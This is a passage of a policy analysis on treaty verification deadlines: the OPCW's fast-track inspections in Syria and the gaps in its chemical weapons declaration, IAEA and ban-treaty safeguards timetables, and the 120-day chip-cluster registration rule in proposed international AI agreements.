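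Standard forms reduced the work of preparing declarations. The OPCW's draft handbook contained every form a state needed, with definitions and tables of due dates, and by 2000 there was also an online adviser and a programme of short courses. The annex also lets a government ask the OPCW for help in compiling its list of other chemical plants. These aids suited small administrations that were willing to comply but did not know what to declare.

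Pressure on late states had a weaker effect, judging by 1998 and 1999. Still, because the deadline was short, the OPCW could tell early which states were late. It could list the missing declarations within weeks of the due date and knew exactly what to ask for. Under the NPT, eighteen months could pass before a state was formally late.

Tanzman and Kellman argued that a prompt declaration was also in a state's own interest. Inspectors who find gaps in the paperwork may ask to see more of a plant, and a government with a good record of declarations can cite that record if another party questions its compliance. These benefits are modest and appeal mainly to states with nothing to hide.

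The figures count every declaration received, whether or not it was complete. By the end of 2024, Syria had been counted among the states that had declared for eleven years, but OPCW specialists were still trying to establish what its declaration had left out.

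## Syria, inspected within weeks of joining, 2013

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September 2013, during a civil war. The first inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October, 17 days later and 13 days before the convention took effect for Syria. This was probably the fastest start to inspections under any arms control treaty. Under the ordinary rules, Syria would have had until 13 November to declare its weapons, and inspectors would have followed. North Korea, by contrast, took more than six years to bring its nuclear safeguards agreement into force.

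### Seven weeks in the autumn of 2013

On 21 August 2013, an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed roughly 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). The United States threatened airstrikes. Syria then agreed to give up its chemical weapons under pressure from Washington and Moscow (Arab News, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*). On the day Syria deposited its instrument of accession, the United States and Russia agreed on a joint plan to remove the weapons.

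Most of the dates that followed come from the OPCW's *Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013), an Executive Council decision dated 27 September. Members adopted it at 12:38 a.m., after a last-minute delay and shortly before the UN Security Council voted on Resolution 2118, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chemical watchdog adopts Syrian disarmament plan*.

| Date | Days after deposit | Step |
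|---|---|---|
| 14 September 2013 | 0 | Syria deposits its instrument and begins applying the convention provisionally |
| 19 September | 5 | Syria gives the OPCW a first account of its agents, munitions and sites |
| 27 September | 13 | The Executive Council sets the timetable |
| 1 October | 17 | Last day for inspections to begin |
| 4 October | 20 | Syria's fuller list is due, with quantities and map coordinates |
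| 14 October | 30 | The convention enters into force for Syria |
| 27 October | 43 | The formal declaration is due; inspectors must have visited every listed facility |
| 1 November | 48 | Syria must have destroyed its production, mixing and filling equipment |
| 15 November | 62 | Last day for the Council to set detailed rules for destroying the rest |
| 30 June 2014 | 289 | Syria must have eliminated all its chemical weapons material and equipment |

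The Council counted its deadlines from the date of its own decision, which brought the formal declaration forward by 17 days. Under the ordinary rules, the first inspections of weapons factories would have fallen between 12 January and 11 February 2014, but the Council wanted them done by 27 October 2013.

Splitting the disclosure into stages also saved time. Inspectors normally work from a state's formal declaration, but in Syria they could start from the early lists while officials were still preparing the full document.

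Syria and the OPCW met nearly all the early deadlines. Syria submitted its declaration on time. By 27 October inspectors had visited 21 of the 23 declared sites, and fighting had kept them from the other two. By 31 October, a day early, Syria had put the equipment at its declared production and filling plants out of use. In their first reports, on 28 October, the heads of the UN and the OPCW noted significant progress and Syrian cooperation, according to The Trench's *Syria's CW declaration*.

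### A member's duties before membership

The OPCW could begin before 14 October because Syria had declared that it would apply the convention provisionally. The legal basis was rather weak, since the convention has no article on provisional application. The Council noted that no member state had objected, and then treated the convention's provisions as having immediate effect for Syria.

Syria did not yet have a member's rights. It attended the Council's meeting of 27 September by special invitation, as "a State not Party", according to the OPCW's meeting report (2013).

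Provisional application may have mattered less than it seems, because Syria had invited an OPCW team to come at once, and a government can consent to a visit without any treaty. But with provisional application, turning inspectors away in early October would have broken a commitment Syria had already made. Under general treaty law, a state can usually end provisional application by announcing that it no longer intends to join. Syria would have lost that option on 14 October.

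### What made the speed possible

The threat of force explains why Syria joined when it did. It had stayed outside the convention for sixteen years, then agreed to join within weeks of the Ghouta attack. Russia's role was also important. It was Syria's main ally and had helped write the plan, so it could not easily encourage Damascus to stall.

The UN Security Council (2013) added a second legal basis in Resolution 2118, expressing its commitment to "immediate international control" over Syria's chemical weapons. The Council required Syria to carry out the OPCW's decision and warned of measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions and military force, if it did not. Any such measures needed another vote, and in February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions over chemical attacks.

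If the OPCW's Director-General reported that Syria was late or uncooperative, the Executive Council had to meet within 24 hours and consider referring the matter to the UN Security Council. Article III.4 of the NPT has no similar procedure for handling delays.

The OPCW already had trained inspectors, but not enough of them for a sudden mission in a war zone. The Council let it hire experts on short contracts and rehire inspectors whose terms had recently ended, and asked member states for voluntary contributions. The Trench's *Draft decision of the OPCW Executive Council on Syrian CW destruction* identified the extra staff and money as necessary to meet the timetable. Other governments later lent ships and destruction plants.

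Finally, inspectors had only 23 sites to visit in a month, a modest number given that American inspectors had covered 129 Soviet missile sites in two months in 1988. The difficulty was reaching the Syrian sites safely when inspections were due to start only four days after the Council's decision.

Much of this would be hard to repeat. The Council wrote that its decision arose from an extraordinary situation and created no precedent. An ordinary new member does not face airstrikes or have two great powers agreeing on its timetable. But a treaty could copy several of the methods, such as short-term hiring and an initial list before the full declaration.

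### The chemicals that left Syria

The Trench reported at the time that Syria's declaration was about a third larger than outsiders had assumed. The international operation removed 1,308 metric tons of chemical agents, according to the Arms Control Association's *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination*.

The later deadlines were missed. The most dangerous chemicals were supposed to leave Syria by 31 December 2013 and most of the rest by 5 February 2014, but the first shipment left in January 2014 and the last on 23 June. Danish and Norwegian ships carried the chemicals away. An American ship neutralised the most dangerous ones at sea that summer, and plants in several countries destroyed the rest. The work ended in January 2016, eighteen months after the target date for eliminating everything.

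The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that all the declared chemicals removed from Syria in 2014 and all 27 declared production facilities have been destroyed. The removal took more than a thousand tonnes of chemicals out of a country where the government had used them and armed groups might have captured them. A slower start would have left them there longer.

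### What the declaration left out

In 2014, the OPCW began raising problems with Syria's declaration. Syria had amended it 20 times by the end of 2024, according to the OPCW's report for that year. The amendments added a production facility, four research and development facilities, work on six more chemical warfare agents and a substantial amount of munitions.

These were major parts of a weapons programme, so clerical error is unlikely to explain all of them. Even after the amendments, the OPCW considered only seven of the 26 issues it had identified to be resolved. The other 19 involved large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared or that inspectors had not been able to verify.

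The 2013 decision gave the OPCW's inspectors "immediate and unfettered" access to any site in Syria, and any member state could name a further site for them to visit. An early start let the inspectors count what was on Syria's list, but they depended on intelligence, documents and people who had worked in the programme to learn where to look for anything missing from it.

Syria also obstructed inspectors who were already at work. In 2021 it reported that a strike had destroyed two gas cylinders that the OPCW had sealed as evidence, but the cylinders were supposed to be at another site 60 kilometres away. Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) also reports that Syria refused a visa and did not answer a proposal for talks in May until August.

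Chemical attacks continued after the declared stock was gone. In January 2026, OPCW investigators reported that they had reasonable grounds to believe a Syrian air force helicopter dropped at least one pressurised cylinder on Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, injuring 35 people. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) presents the case as part of a pattern under the former government.

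The Arms Control Association reports that Syria's government kept and used sarin, chlorine and sulfur mustard during the war. Chlorine complicates any declaration because a state may hold it for ordinary purposes and must declare it only if it intends to use it as a weapon. Sarin has no comparable everyday purpose, so its continued use is better evidence that Syria had kept back part of its programme.

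In July 2020, after investigators had attributed three attacks in March 2017 to the Syrian air force, the Executive Council set another deadline. Syria had 90 days to declare the facilities behind those attacks, declare any remaining weapons and resolve every outstanding issue with its declaration. It had done none of this by the October deadline. The following April the member states suspended several of Syria's rights in the organisation, including its vote, but its declaration remained incomplete.

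### Findings since the fall of Assad

President Bashar al-Assad fled on 8 December 2024. Global Issues' *Syria* (2025) reports that the OPCW's Director-General visited Damascus two months later, after what the OPCW called "11 years of obstruction". OPCW teams began visiting suspected sites in March 2025 and have been in the country more or less continuously since October 2025, apart from a suspension in spring 2026 because of regional fighting.

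Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, but the OPCW now has information that more than 100 others may have been involved. That figure is an estimate, and some of the sites may have no connection with the programme. By late May 2026 the teams had visited more than 20 locations and judged that at least four might have to be declared.

The new government has also supplied documents and helped the OPCW interview people from the old programme. In January 2026 it handed over 34 boxes containing more than 50,000 pages. Samples from deteriorated, buried barrels contained two chemical warfare agents. In March the Director-General told the Executive Council that the new information supported the earlier conclusion that the former government had withheld information about the extent of its programme.

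The clearest evidence came in May, when inspectors found dozens of aerial bombs and rockets at undeclared sites in the northern coastal and central regions, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Security Council that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta in 2013, according to the UN's account of the meeting. The bombs matched types used in two attacks in 2017, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*.

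Abdulghany, writing for a Syrian human rights group, calls the 2013 declaration a deliberate fraud in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* (2026). The OPCW has used more cautious language. Russia's representative told the Security Council that the new findings needed careful and depoliticised checking. But it is hard to see how officials could have overlooked such weapons at several sites, and the present Syrian government accepts that they came from the old programme.

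Once inspectors had found the bombs, the ordinary procedure worked quickly. Syria added 42 of them to its declaration and destroyed them in August under OPCW verification. This was the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026). In early November an OPCW team identified what it believes is more equipment for making or using chemical weapons. Syria announced the destruction of a first chemical missile on 26 November, according to *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026).

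Syria regained its voting rights in July, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). The original terms had required it to complete all the measures set in 2020 first, and in late May it had completed none. But in November 2025 the member states had allowed the Executive Council to restore the rights based on any progress Syria had made. This seems reasonable, since the new government was helping inspectors uncover its predecessor's weapons and could not yet know everything it had to declare.

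### Whether a longer grace period would have helped

A state in Syria's position should arguably get more time. Officials had a week to supply a detailed list and a month to finish the declaration, while their government was fighting a war. Some later amendments may have corrected honest mistakes. The present government's experience also suggests that a willing state can struggle with the task. It has told other members it lacks the resources and expertise to deal with the remnants alone, and the OPCW agrees.

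But the Assad government had eleven years to correct its first declaration. Haste could explain an omission in October 2013, though not why 19 issues were still open at the end of 2024 or why Syria completed none of the measures it had 90 days to take in 2020. The main obstacle seems to have been unwillingness, which a later deadline would not have removed.

More time might well have made Syria's declaration less complete. The threat of airstrikes was at its strongest in September 2013, when Syria disclosed more than outsiders expected. With six months to prepare, the government could have moved more of its stock or waited for the pressure to ease. But it may have decided what to keep before it joined, in which case a longer period would have made little difference to what it hid. Even then, the delay would have left the declared weapons in its possession for longer.

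A different weakness of the timetable was that it set firm dates for inspecting the declared facilities but none for establishing whether the declaration was complete. Inspectors had to visit other sites "as soon as possible" if a member state named them, but this was little help when nobody knew where to look. A firm date for completeness would have been difficult to enforce, as the failure of 2020 shows, but inspectors could still start early with the first list and revise it as they learned more.

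Evidence can be lost during a delay even when a government is cooperating. In August 2025, former officials reported 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo to the OPCW. The OPCW and the Syrian authorities postponed the visit because the area was unsafe, and the OPCW asked the authorities to protect the cylinders in place. When inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said the cylinders had been removed on 24 December and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard. Inspectors found only components there that might have come from them.

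## Nuclear deadlines since 1997 and the states that still miss them

The chemical inspectors in Syria had deadlines for visiting what the government had declared, but no deadline for finding anything it had left out. Nuclear inspectors had faced the same problem in Iraq and North Korea in the early 1990s. The IAEA's main response was the Additional Protocol, whose model text its Board approved in May 1997. A state that accepts the protocol takes on new deadlines as well as wider inspections.

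### The Additional Protocol's clocks

The model protocol has separate time limits for information and for access.

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| First declaration, on most subjects | 180 days from the protocol's entry into force |
| Annual update | By 15 May, covering the previous calendar year |
| Report on exports of listed nuclear equipment | 60 days from the end of each quarter |
| Visas for inspectors | One month from the request |
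| Access to a location | At least 24 hours after the IAEA gives notice |
| Access to another building on a site that inspectors are already visiting | At least two hours after notice, or less in exceptional circumstances |

The first declaration takes more work than the list of nuclear material that a comprehensive safeguards agreement requires. The state has to describe its uranium mines, every building on its nuclear sites, any fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make items such as centrifuge parts, and its nuclear plans for the next ten years. Much of this information belongs to universities and private companies, which probably explains the longer period. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows only 30 days for a similar survey of industry, and many of its founding members were late.

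A state that brings both its comprehensive agreement and its protocol into force on 3 March must submit its list of nuclear material by 30 April and its first declaration under the protocol by 30 August. Inspectors can start work between those dates, because the comprehensive agreement already lets them visit on a week's notice. Liou explains that the protocol also lets them enter any building on a nuclear site and take environmental samples at particular locations. The samples can reveal traces of undeclared material.

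The IAEA has no deadline for judging what it receives. If it is satisfied, it draws what it calls the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities. According to EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), a speech to the agency's Board, the IAEA has reached this conclusion for 75 states and is still evaluating 63 others that have both agreements in force. The 180-day deadline is therefore for giving the agency a fuller account of a country's nuclear work, and the agency may not be able to vouch for that account until years later.

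A more serious gap is that the NPT sets no deadline for accepting the protocol. Its eighteen-month deadline applies only to the comprehensive agreement. By 30 June 2025, 28 years after the Board approved the model, 144 states had a protocol in force and 47 states with safeguards agreements did not, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Regional treaties set a deadline for a few states. The 2006 treaty banning nuclear weapons from Central Asia gave its five parties eighteen months to bring both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol into force.

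A state may also apply the protocol provisionally while it waits for its parliament to approve it. This lets inspectors in sooner, but the state can stop more easily than it could after ratifying. Iran began applying its protocol provisionally in January 2016 and stopped in February 2021.

### The old numbers in the ban treaty of 2017

Negotiators at the United Nations adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, often called the ban treaty, on 7 July 2017. It took effect on 22 January 2021. For a state that joins later, it takes effect 90 days after the state deposits its instrument of ratification or accession. Its safeguards articles use the same 180-day and eighteen-month deadlines as the NPT, which came from the Latin American treaty of 1967.

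Every party must first send a declaration to the UN Secretary-General within 30 days after the treaty takes effect for it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the same deadline, but the nuclear declaration is much simpler. A state reports whether it has nuclear weapons, whether it once had them and eliminated them, and whether it hosts any that belong to another country. Nearly every government can answer those questions without a survey.

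A state's safeguards duties depend on its history with nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* sets out most of the differences.

| Kind of state | Talks with the IAEA begin | Agreement in force |
|---|---|---|
| No nuclear weapons since July 2017, comprehensive agreement already in force | No new talks needed | The state must keep its existing safeguards |
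| No nuclear weapons since July 2017, no comprehensive agreement | Within 180 days of the treaty taking effect for it | Within 18 months of the same date |
| Had nuclear weapons after July 2017 but eliminated them before joining | Within 180 days of the treaty taking effect for it | Within 18 months of the same date |
| Joins while it still has nuclear weapons | By the day it finishes eliminating them | Within 18 months of the start of talks |

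A state in the first row must have an Additional Protocol only if it already had one in force when the ban treaty took effect in 2021. A state in the second row needs only a comprehensive safeguards agreement. States that have given up nuclear weapons must accept safeguards that give credible assurance about undeclared as well as declared material, which in practice requires both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol. This stricter standard has not yet applied to any state because no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty.

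For states without nuclear weapons, the ban treaty's drafters also fixed a weakness in the NPT's clause. The NPT counts its eighteen months from the start of negotiations but does not define when negotiations start. The ban treaty counts both the 180 days for opening talks and the eighteen months for finishing them from the day it takes effect for the state. A government that waits the full 180 days therefore has about a year left to finish the talks, and it gains nothing by arguing over when they began.

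A state that joined with nuclear weapons would have far longer. It would first have 60 days to submit a plan for eliminating its weapons programme, according to the treaty text reproduced by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). In 2022 the parties set ten years as the normal limit for destroying the weapons. The state could wait until the end of that work to open safeguards talks and then take another eighteen months. The treaty does not specify safeguards for the years in between, when the state would be handling large amounts of weapons material. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor notes that the elimination plan could include them, but this is a long period to leave to negotiation.

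The ban treaty's deadline has had mixed results so far. Guinea-Bissau brought its agreement into force on 23 June 2022, almost fifteen months before its deadline of 15 September 2023, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *States Parties*. It was still more than forty years late under the NPT, which it had joined in 1976. Timor-Leste joined the ban treaty in June 2022 and had until March 2024 to bring its agreement into force, but did so only in the second half of that year. The IAEA was encouraging both countries to finish anyway, so it is hard to attribute much of their progress to the new deadline.

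The treaty's first review conference ended in New York on 4 December 2026. Governments adopted a political declaration and nine decisions and agreed to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear weapons use and testing, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports that the declaration rejected nuclear deterrence and called on other states to join. Neither outlet reports any decision on the safeguards deadlines. The conference could not have changed the 180-day or eighteen-month deadline by decision alone, because both are in the treaty's text and the parties would have to ratify an amendment.

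### From 51 late states to one

The number of NPT parties without a comprehensive agreement in force has fallen almost to zero.

| Date | NPT parties without a comprehensive agreement in force |
|---|---|
| 1990 | 51 |
| End of 2017 | 12 |
| End of 2018 | 11 |
| End of 2023 | 4 |
| End of 2024 | 3 |
| 30 June 2025 | 3 |
| June 2026 | 1, by subtraction |

The counts for 2017 and 2018 are from the IAEA's annual safeguards statements. The 2023 figure is from a Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) table that compares two of those statements. The IAEA's latest total, in its 2025 report, is three. According to EEAS, Guinea and Somalia then brought their agreements into force in 2026, so Equatorial Guinea is the only state left. Other lists can be slightly longer because they include states outside the NPT. At the end of 2024, for example, the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor also counted South Sudan, which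 had not joined the NPT and so had no deadline under it.

Equatorial Guinea never brought its 1986 agreement into force. Almost forty years later, in the year to June 2025, the IAEA's Board approved a new agreement for the country, this time with the revised small quantities protocol and an Additional Protocol.

Help from the IAEA probably did more than the deadline to reduce the number of states without a safeguards agreement. Under the agency's plan of action for promoting these agreements, its staff and member states offer expertise to governments that have yet to conclude one. In the year to June 2025, they visited Sierra Leone, took part in events for four other countries and consulted diplomats in Geneva, New York and Vienna. A similar OPCW project from 2000 to 2002 helped members of the Chemical Weapons Convention finish overdue declarations.

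### What lateness costs

The IAEA publishes a conclusion each year about the states in which it applies safeguards. It reports that it reached one for 175 of 190 states for 2024. It could not draw a conclusion about the three NPT parties that lacked a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

A state that misses the deadline faces no other automatic consequence. The NPT sets no penalty, and its ban on nuclear supplies may go decades without affecting a country that has no nuclear industry.

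A state can also meet the deadline and still receive no conclusion. For 2024, the IAEA withheld its conclusion from the other 15 of the 190 states. These states had comprehensive agreements in force but kept the original small quantities protocol, which rules out inspections. JAEA's comparison shows that this policy was new, since the IAEA had not withheld its conclusion from any of them for 2023.

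The change gives some indication of whether withholding a conclusion puts pressure on governments. In the year to June 2025, five states replaced the original protocol with the revised one and Saudi Arabia gave up its protocol altogether, leaving thirteen states with the original text. Some governments may have acted to avoid appearing in the agency's list of exceptions, but states had been switching to the revised protocol since 2005, so the new policy may have had little influence.

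### Whether a deadline matters where there is little to inspect

Governments and inspectors have had fair reason to tolerate most of these delays. The typical late state has no reactor, no enrichment plant and little or no nuclear material. Inspectors' time is limited, and the IAEA's plan gives priority to states with substantial nuclear activities.

The IAEA's current method for planning inspections also supports this view. The agency estimates how long each state it covers would need to obtain material for a weapon by each possible route. It groups the routes into those that would take up to two years, two to five years, and five years or more, and puts the most effort into the shortest. It has so far applied the latest version of the method only to states with the broader conclusion. But for a country with no nuclear plants or specialists, every route would presumably take five years or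 more, so an agreement that came a few years late would give it little head start.

The most worrying gap in the IAEA's knowledge is in Iran, which has had a comprehensive agreement for decades. According to EEAS, the agency could draw no conclusion for 2025 about material that Iran had previously declared at several facilities, and it could not verify the country's highly enriched uranium. The agreement gives the agency a legal claim to see that material, but inspectors still cannot say where it all is. This is a much more serious problem than a missing agreement with a country that has no nuclear plants.

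But the defence partly assumes that these states have little or no nuclear material, which only safeguards can test. If a state has never sent the IAEA a declaration, the agency has no formal account of its nuclear material to check. Outsiders can be fairly sure that the state has no power reactor, but less sure about small stocks or uranium passing through its ports. The paperwork is also light for such a country, since the revised small quantities protocol requires little more than an initial report and acceptance of possible inspections. A small administration may need help with it, but that hardly explains a delay of forty years.

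A country's nuclear plans can also change. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Equatorial Guinea signed a memorandum with Russia in 2026 on nuclear energy, covering power generation, nuclear medicine and agriculture. Working groups are to look for projects, and Russia is to train specialists. This does not mean that a reactor is close, but it gives the government a practical reason to finish its safeguards agreement, because the NPT's supply rule would block fuel deliveries without one. It also weakens the argument that the country can be left alone because it has no nuclear programme.

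Tolerating delays that did little harm on their own made the deadline look optional, which made it harder to press a serious case such as North Korea's. This is probably the stronger argument for enforcing the deadline.

Only one state is still late, so any new party that missed its eighteen-month deadline would stand out immediately. There will be few chances to test this, because almost every country has already joined the NPT.

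### The failed NPT conference of May 2026

The parties to the NPT review the treaty every five years, and the 2026 conference could have addressed the last missing agreement. *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document* (2026), an unofficial comparison of two early drafts, quotes their paragraphs on the subject. An anonymous user made the comparison and nobody has verified it, but its count of one remaining state fits the figures above. In the 6 May draft, the conference would have encouraged that state to conclude a comprehensive agreement, and the draft from a week later changed the verb to "urges".

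The same drafts described concluding an Additional Protocol as a sovereign decision for each state, and the second added the word "voluntary". They encouraged states without a protocol to conclude one as soon as possible and to apply it provisionally in the meantime. The text would therefore have set no deadline, although some parties wanted the protocol to become a general obligation.

The conference ended on 22 May without adopting any substantive document. According to *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026), the main dispute still open on the last day was over Iran. The United States insisted on an explicit reference to Iran's failure to comply with its safeguards agreement, and Iran refused. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, did not put his final draft to the parties because he could see that they would not agree. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman,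 2026) compares the outcome to those of 2015 and 2022, when a single regional issue also blocked agreement.

Late safeguards agreements do not appear to have caused the failure. In 1990, too, the parties drafted an appeal to late states but did not adopt it because they could not agree on the rest of the document. The 2026 wording, at least in the two early drafts, would not have set a new deadline for the remaining state or a penalty for missing one.

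## Start dates in proposals for an AI agreement, 2023–2026

States that are late under the nuclear and chemical treaties answer to an inspectorate, but no international body inspects the data centres where companies train and run AI systems, and no treaty requires governments to admit such inspectors. Start dates for AI inspections exist only in proposals, and researchers have written much more about how to check an agreement than about when the checks should begin.

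In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues count only a handful of papers from 2023 to 2025 on verifying rules for the most advanced AI. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed checking large-scale AI training by monitoring the chips, and Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international system for certifying states' oversight of civilian AI. Baker and colleagues compare verification methods but leave open which organisation should carry them out. Two closely related draft treaties from 2025 go further and set a deadline in days.

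### The 120-day rule

The more developed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. The agreement is meant to stop anyone from building AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task until it can be done safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 computer arithmetic operations (FLOP) and monitor those that use more than 10^22.

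Operations are hard to count from outside a building, so the draft starts with a count of chips. Its unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. The draft defines a "covered chip cluster" as any set of AI chips above 16 H100-equivalents, in one place or networked together. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in the same building would qualify. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

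Within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, each party must find all covered clusters on its territory, bring them into declared facilities and send a register to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's expert staff. The register lists the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. The party must update it at least every 90 days. If the agreement entered into force on 1 March 2028, the first registers would be due by 29 June and the first updates by 27 September.

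| Step in the MIRI draft | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Register covered clusters and consolidate them | 120 days from entry into force |
| Update the register | At least every 90 days |
| Give notice before moving AI chips | At least 14 days |
| Respond to another party's concern | 36 hours to acknowledge it, 5 days to explain |
| Admit a challenge inspection | Within 24 hours of the council's call |
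| Begin continuous monitoring at declared sites | No date |
| Create a national agency to oversee restricted AI research | No date |

Scher and colleagues describe many of their numbers as best guesses that need more study. They do not explain how they arrived at 120 days. They cite START I as a precedent for declaring sites, but do not connect the figure to that treaty's 120-day baseline period.

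The training thresholds explain the limit of 16 chips. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second at the low precision that suits AI training. If 16 of them achieve half that speed in practice, they perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second together, and would reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 in 7.3 days and the banned level of 10^24 in two years. A group with an unregistered cluster just below the limit could therefore do a small training run that it should have reported, but a banned run would take too long to be practical.

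A cluster of 100 H100s would need 117 days to reach the banned level, so its owner could just finish a forbidden run before the register was due at 120 days. A cluster of 10,000 would need little more than a day, although the largest clusters are the hardest to hide. The ban on training has no grace period, so these runs would be illegal from the start, but the other parties might not yet know that the smaller cluster existed.

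### Whether governments could meet it

Scher and colleagues expect governments to locate large data centres within days or weeks. Intelligence services can probably find sites with around 10,000 H100-equivalents because of their size and power use. It is less clear whether they can find sites with 1,000, and finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. A government would have to find small clusters through compulsory reporting, sales records and interviews with the technicians who build data centres, and some owners would have good reason not to report them. The draft estimates that between 100,000 and a million H100s have already been smuggled into China.

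Consolidation could take longer than the search. Owners of large data centres could generally leave their chips in place and accept monitoring, but some smaller owners would have to move theirs to a larger site and use them remotely. That site might first need more space and power. Every move also requires 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval, so a government that wanted to finish on day 120 would have to give its last notice by day 106. An appendix to the same draft staggers registration by cluster size and allows two years for the smallest covered clusters, which suggests that the 120-day rule may not work for all of them.

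Governments would need legal powers over private companies too. As a precedent, Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 American law that applied the Chemical Weapons Convention to industry. The United States submitted its industry declaration about three years late because it had to wait for that law, which suggests that a 120-day deadline could be hard to meet. A government that intended to meet the MIRI deadline would pass its law before the agreement entered into force.

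### What happens until monitoring works

The draft sets no date for inspectors to arrive, but it restricts activities that have not been verified. If the technical body finds that it cannot be sure what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors or other approved methods must confirm that they stay off. Chip factories must stop making AI chips until acceptable tracking is in place. A training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP cannot begin until American and Chinese inspectors at the site have approved it in writing.

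These rules reverse an incentive in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which North Korea could run its reactor for years while its safeguards agreement was overdue. A country that obstructed the monitoring of its declared AI chips would lose the use of them. The default is also more practical than the "guillotine" of 1967, which would have given inspectors rights that a host country could still block by refusing them entry.

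But the rule for existing chips depends on a finding by the technical body, so it is not automatic. Any member of the Executive Council can veto that body's decisions, and the council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could block a finding that its own chips had to be shut down. Each would be under great pressure to do so, because a shutdown would interrupt commercial services that people use every day.

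A missed register deadline raises a similar problem. The council can require more monitoring, require a party to give up hardware or call for sanctions, but it acts by consensus, so it could not penalise either founding power without that power's consent. The draft also allows any party to take "protective actions" on its own, up to military strikes, against a state that is trying to build superintelligence. A late register alone would hardly be enough evidence of that. If one of the two states with the most advanced AI is simply late, the draft offers little beyond complaints and the threat that the other side will stop complying.

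### The missing clock for later joiners

The deadline for the first register runs from "the Agreement entering into force", but none of the draft's 15 articles specifies how that happens. The draft sets no minimum number of ratifications, names no depositary and has no procedure for joining later.

Suppose again that the agreement enters into force on 1 March 2028 and a third country joins on 1 June 2030. Read literally, the rule would make that country's register due on 29 June 2028, almost two years before it joined. Its lawyers could argue that the 120 days were meant for the founders and that it has no fixed deadline. The duty to update a register every 90 days might be the best basis for a working deadline, because it applies to "each Party". But the draft sets no start date for a newcomer's first 90 days, and it would be odd to give a newcomer less time for its first register than the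 founders had.

This omission matters more than it would in a treaty with fixed membership. Scher and colleagues want the coalition to grow from a core led by two states to include as many countries as possible, so later joiners could easily become the majority. A new party would immediately find it easier to buy AI chips, because sales to parties have a presumption of approval and sales to outsiders a presumption of denial. The coalition would track chips the country bought after joining, but those it already had could go unrecorded while the parties argued about the deadline, because continuous monitoring applies only at declared sites.

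Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's AI chips, is a further complication. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could accept inspections under a separate arrangement, as it does for nuclear material, without becoming a party to the agreement. A deadline counted from the agreement's entry into force would not clearly apply to that arrangement either.

A simple fix for ordinary members would be to count the 120 days from the date the agreement takes effect for each state, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for its declaration deadline. Each new party would then have its own deadline. Taiwan's arrangement would need a separate start date.

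### The version published with the book

The other draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The two drafts have the same 120 days, 90-day updates and starting point, and neither has an article on joining later. They differ mainly in who does the checking.

| | Version published with the book | MIRI version of November 2025 |
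|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | A new International Superintelligence Agency | The parties, with a technical body to coordinate them |
| Executive Council | 15 seats: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China at first |
| Approval of a challenge inspection | Majority vote | Consensus |
| Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | May proceed if the agency has not responded in 30 days, unless it extends the period | Need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
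| Moving chips | The agency must have a chance to observe | The technical body must approve |

The book's timetable looks harder to keep. As its notes point out, the NPT could assign work to the IAEA, which had existed since 1957, but an AI treaty would have to create its own agency. Before anyone could check a register, the parties would have to adopt a budget and elect ten council members, the council would have to appoint a director-general, and the agency would have to hire and train inspectors. The chemical inspectorate had more than four years to prepare. Neither AI draft provides for a preparatory commission, so under the book's version the agency could have almost no staff when it receives the first registers.

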